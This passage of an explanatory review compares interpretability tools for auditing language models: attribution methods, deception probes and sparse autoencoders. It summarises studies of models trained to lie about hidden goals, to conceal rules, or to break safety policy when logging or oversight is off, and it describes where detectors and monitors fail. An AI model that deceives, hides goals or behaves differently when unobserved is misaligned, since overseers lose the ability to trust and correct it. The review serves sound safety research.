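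Internal methods did worse on models trained more strongly not to confess, where they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. The comparison did not include input attribution.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did test it in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, each using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten named facts. In one scenario, the decision was whether to violate a safety policy, and the facts included the level of oversight and whether logging was on. Some models gave true explanations of their rules, some gave false ones, and some were not trained to give explanations. An auditor built from two language models saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

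When explanations were missing or false, using gradients to attribute the decisions to the ten facts raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing (the technique behind attribution graphs) gave no reliable benefit. When the explanations were true, no internal method did better than asking the model.

This is the best evidence that input attribution can help safety researchers. An auditor who learned that a model was more likely to break a rule when logging was off would have good reason to worry. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that attributions can't guarantee correct predictions, but they can still suggest which facts to change in the next test.

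However, the test suited attribution because every hidden rule was about the inputs and the auditor knew which ten facts might matter. The gain was also modest and came from gradient methods related to SHAP, so LIME or Kernel SHAP might not do as well.

### Reading deception from activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The best probes were right more than 90% of the time, but those trained on models with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than guessing. When the researchers looked for separate directions in the activations that carry information about deception, they found at least 20 in each model they analysed, and nearly 100 in some. A probe that relies on one direction may therefore miss lies that show up along another.

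*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training data and worse than guessing on other data. It describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. A language model that read only the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it missed lies that depended on the lying model's knowledge, which the transcripts didn't show. The only tested probe that detected those lies had been trained on the benchmark itself.

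Probes have the clearest advantage on lies of this kind. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had learned the goal in training, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts were structurally identical, but a probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995.

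Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, nearly all written by other models. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in a similar setting with hidden goals, so the data and the type of probe seem to matter a lot.

Their probes detect statements that a model believes are false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. For the hidden goals, they inferred each model's beliefs from its training. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda warn that the beliefs and motives of even specially trained models are hard to establish, and that researchers lack enough clear examples of strategic deception to test a detector properly. The result is therefore strong evidence that probes can recognise planted lies, but weaker evidence that they can detect deception in a model that starts deceiving people without such training.

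### Disappointing results from internal methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests disguised by new tricks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that simple probes on the raw activations detected these requests almost perfectly. Probes limited to about 20 of the autoencoder's patterns worked on familiar data but did clearly worse on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, partly because other groups had also reported poor results.

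The autoencoders did help the team find a fault in its data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and were formatted differently, for example with brackets at the end, which a probe could use as a shortcut. LIME had exposed the same kind of problem in the newsgroup classifier when it highlighted "Posting". Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such faults about as well as autoencoders.

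Sparse autoencoders may also miss the patterns that a network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data with known patterns, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those patterns. Results may differ for real networks, but nobody has a list of their true patterns to check against.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in English. One network writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from it. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one such system by using its second network to judge descriptions. The network ranked the right description above one of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one false claim, it ranked the true version higher only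 60.2% of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing because there were just 35 comparisons. A safety researcher who read the descriptions could therefore learn the general topic but get the crucial detail wrong.

### Why input attribution has played a small part

The technical limits don't fully explain why LIME and SHAP have contributed so little to safety research. Gradient attribution did better than more ambitious tools in Zhong and colleagues' test, and ContextCite can find instructions planted in a prompt, which are a security problem. Researchers could have used input attribution more often to suggest hypotheses, then tested them by other means.

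One reason may be that the two groups of researchers have different aims and read different work. The *AuditBench* paper compares many tools but cites neither the LIME paper nor the SHAP paper. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda cite safety researchers who, as early as 2016, saw detecting strategic deception as a key use of interpretability. That is a very different task from explaining a credit score to an applicant. A missing citation is only weak evidence that the groups read different work, though, since researchers may know about a method and consider it unsuitable.

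Demand from companies probably mattered more. Tree SHAP already served banks and hospitals well, and a boosted-tree loan model has no hidden goals to detect. The people who developed and used SHAP therefore had good reason to work on speed, plots and background data instead.

The inventors' move to behavioural testing probably mattered least, because other researchers kept adapting attribution to language models, for example in SPEX and ContextCite.

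Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and auditing agent, so it would be fairly easy to test whether safety researchers have overlooked something useful. Someone could give the agent ContextCite as its additional tool and see whether it finds more than 35.5% of the hidden behaviours.
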